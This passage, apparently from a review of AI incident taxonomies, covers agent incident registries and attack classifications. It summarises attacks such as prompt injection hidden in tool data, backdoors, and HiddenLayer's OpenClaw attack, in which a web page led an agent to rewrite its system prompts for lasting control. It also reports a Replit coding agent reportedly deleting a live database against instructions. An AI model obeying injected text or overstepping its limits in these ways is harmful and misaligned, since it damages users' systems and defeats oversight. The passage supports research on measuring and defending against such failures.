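Policies, papers and incident records each leave out different problems, so the differences between them don't mean that companies and researchers simply neglect the most common ones. Bug bounties pay for faults that the company can fix, and OpenAI argues that faults in a model's behaviour often can't be fixed one at a time. Security conferences publish little of the research on discrimination. Incident records can include a chatbot's racist answer because journalists can see it, but a company may never discover that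 someone has copied its model. A taxonomy of technical attacks would therefore look fairly complete when compared with the policies or papers, but badly incomplete when compared with the incidents.

Taxonomies can influence these records too. The bug-bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd have built OWASP's Top 10 for LLMs into their own classifications, so researchers choose from its categories when they submit a flaw. If someone later tested OWASP's list on those submissions, it would fit well partly because researchers had used its categories to file them.

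Piao and colleagues also conclude that companies addressed AI flaws later than academics did. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, and the first companies to explicitly accept reports of such attacks were Google and Microsoft in 2023. The study also dates a note on "prompt injection" by the software company Asana to 2020, which looks doubtful because Simon Willison coined the term two years later. Asana may have added the note later to a page that dates from 2020.

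### A registry for AI agents

General incident databases rarely record the details that matter for AI agents, such as which tools an agent could use and whether anyone approved its actions. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

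The researchers started with 602 candidate incidents from 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, and merged 115 duplicates. Every record needs a working link to a source and an exact quotation as evidence that the event happened. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked this evidence. The rule makes the records easy to check, although a quotation only proves that a source made the claim.

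Each record has separate fields for the part of the system involved, the agent's autonomy, what triggered the event, who or what acted, and whether anyone suffered real harm. A field is marked "unknown" if the source doesn't mention that detail. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The registry lists the deletion as real harm, but EchoLeak only as a demonstration.

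| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt by real attackers | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported to the company | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Researchers can use these fields to check what a set of safety tests leaves out. Kumar and colleagues did this for InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 tests in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that a tool returns to the agent. They matched the tests to the registry's list of 12 parts of agent systems and found that the tests covered three: workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents. Every test involved an attacker, so none could reproduce the Replit failure or the 91 others in which an agent went wrong by itself. To cover those failures, test designers would have to vary the agent's workload and permissions and check whether it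 does damage without any malicious text.

InjecAgent covers only prompt injection by design, so companies would be mistaken to treat a good score as evidence that an agent is safe. The comparison also doesn't show which gap to fill first, because the number of records for a mechanism depends on who publishes.

For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources don't describe what happened to the system's safeguards, so readers can't use the registry to learn which defences work. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, and Kumar and colleagues report no measure of agreement between the two.

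They matched all 451 records within the scope of OWASP's list for agents to at least one of its ten risks. This is another perfect fit, but it comes partly from rules written for the purpose, and they warn that it doesn't validate the list. More usefully, they report that 350 of the 451 records match more than one risk.

### One main cause per attack

Multiple labels make attacks harder to count, because the category totals add up to more than the number of attacks. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against agents and identifies 284 attacks. It avoids double counting by giving each attack one main class out of eight, according to its "decisive causal mechanism". Separate fields record other features, such as how the attack arrived and what damage it did.

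In one example of a dispute that the rule settles, an attacker plants a backdoor in a model, and a trigger later activates it while the agent is using a tool. One coder called this a tool attack and the other called it a backdoor. The reviewers chose backdoor because tool use was only the moment when the hidden behaviour appeared.

The rule is harder to apply to HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw, in which a web page made the agent run a script that altered its system prompts, so the attacker could keep sending commands. At least three classes are plausible:

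| What the analyst treats as the attack | Decisive cause | Main class |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the agent to obey a web page | It confuses data with instructions | Prompt injection |
| Running a script on the computer | It can execute commands | Computer-use and coding-agent attacks |
| Keeping control afterwards | The instructions persist | Memory poisoning |

Without the hidden instructions nothing happens, and without the change to the system prompt the attacker gets one script but no lasting control, so asking which step was essential doesn't settle which label to use. An analyst could also record two attacks, since the later commands take effect at a different time and by a different route. Truong-Le and colleagues allow a split when the process differs materially, but not merely because an attack has several stages, so this case could go either way. Prompt injection seems the best single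 label, because stopping it would have prevented the rest of the attack.

Agreement between the two coders depends heavily on such decisions. They chose the same main class for 79% of the 159 attacks that could be compared (kappa 0.75). But one coder had found 280 attacks and the other 251, and only 164 of the 367 different entries appeared on both lists. They therefore agreed on both the attack and its class in about 125 of 367 cases, or 34%. Some of the unmatched entries probably describe the same attacks but divide them differently.

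Giving each entry one main class is still useful for a summary, as long as readers don't mistake the counts for prevalence. Tool attacks form the largest class, with 70 entries across 21 papers, while prompt injection has 57 entries across 38 papers. Someone choosing defences would do better to search the separate fields, where the OpenClaw attack could appear under web content, script execution and persistence.

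### Testing the categories on later incidents

None of these studies ran a time-split test, in which researchers fix a taxonomy and then score it on later incidents. Huwyler used incidents from the months before publication. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares 2024 with 2025 to find trends in harm, not to test categories fixed in advance.

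The AI Incident Database would suit such a test because it publishes downloadable snapshots. Researchers could apply Huwyler's nine categories, as they stood in November 2025, to events from 2026. They should select incidents by event date, since people sometimes submit old cases, and wait a few months for late reports. Huwyler's taxonomy doesn't predict how often each threat will occur, so the main results would be the share of incidents that fit the categories poorly and how closely coders agree.

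The Agent Incident Registry's field for what set off an event has eight values, and 113 of the 487 records (23%) are under "other". Researchers could use that share as a baseline. If it rose to 35% among the following year's events, agents would probably be failing in ways the scheme doesn't name. The registry also keeps the original description behind each value, so researchers could add a category later and re-sort the old records. This would help with the problem, raised by Sidhu and colleagues, that revising categories usually makes old and new figures impossible to compare.

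### Why the counts cannot give rates

Even a taxonomy that passed this test would not show how often AI systems fail. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a count of incidents mixes three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose the number of recorded incidents triples in a year. If use of the systems doubled and the share of incidents reported rose by half, those two changes would explain the whole increase (2 × 1.5 = 3), and the systems would be no more dangerous than before. Voluntary reports supply only the number of incidents recorded. If the share reported stayed the same, researchers could compare the two years without knowing it, but they would still need to know how much use had grown.

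Mengesha and colleagues' own case study shows how much incident counts can depend on the unit counted. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. Matching entries rose sixfold, from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The number of conversations those entries represented rose at least five-thousandfold, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries described large groups of users instead of individuals.

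Comparisons within a single database can also mislead. Among the registry's records of generative AI agents that acted, real harm occurred in 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents but only 8% of those involving assistants. This gap is a poor measure of how much danger autonomy adds, because most of the assistant records are flaws that researchers found before anyone was harmed. Among actual attacks and failures, harm occurred at similar rates, in 30 of 33 records for autonomous agents and 6 of 7 for assistants.

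The overall share of records with real harm also depends on a few prolific publishers. One independent research site supplied 75 of these 336 records, and leaving it out raises that share from 24% to 31%.

To calculate a rate, researchers would need companies to disclose how much people use their systems and report every failure of an agreed kind. New laws will provide only part of this. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, and California has a narrower requirement for developers of the most advanced models. Neither requires anyone to publish the reports.
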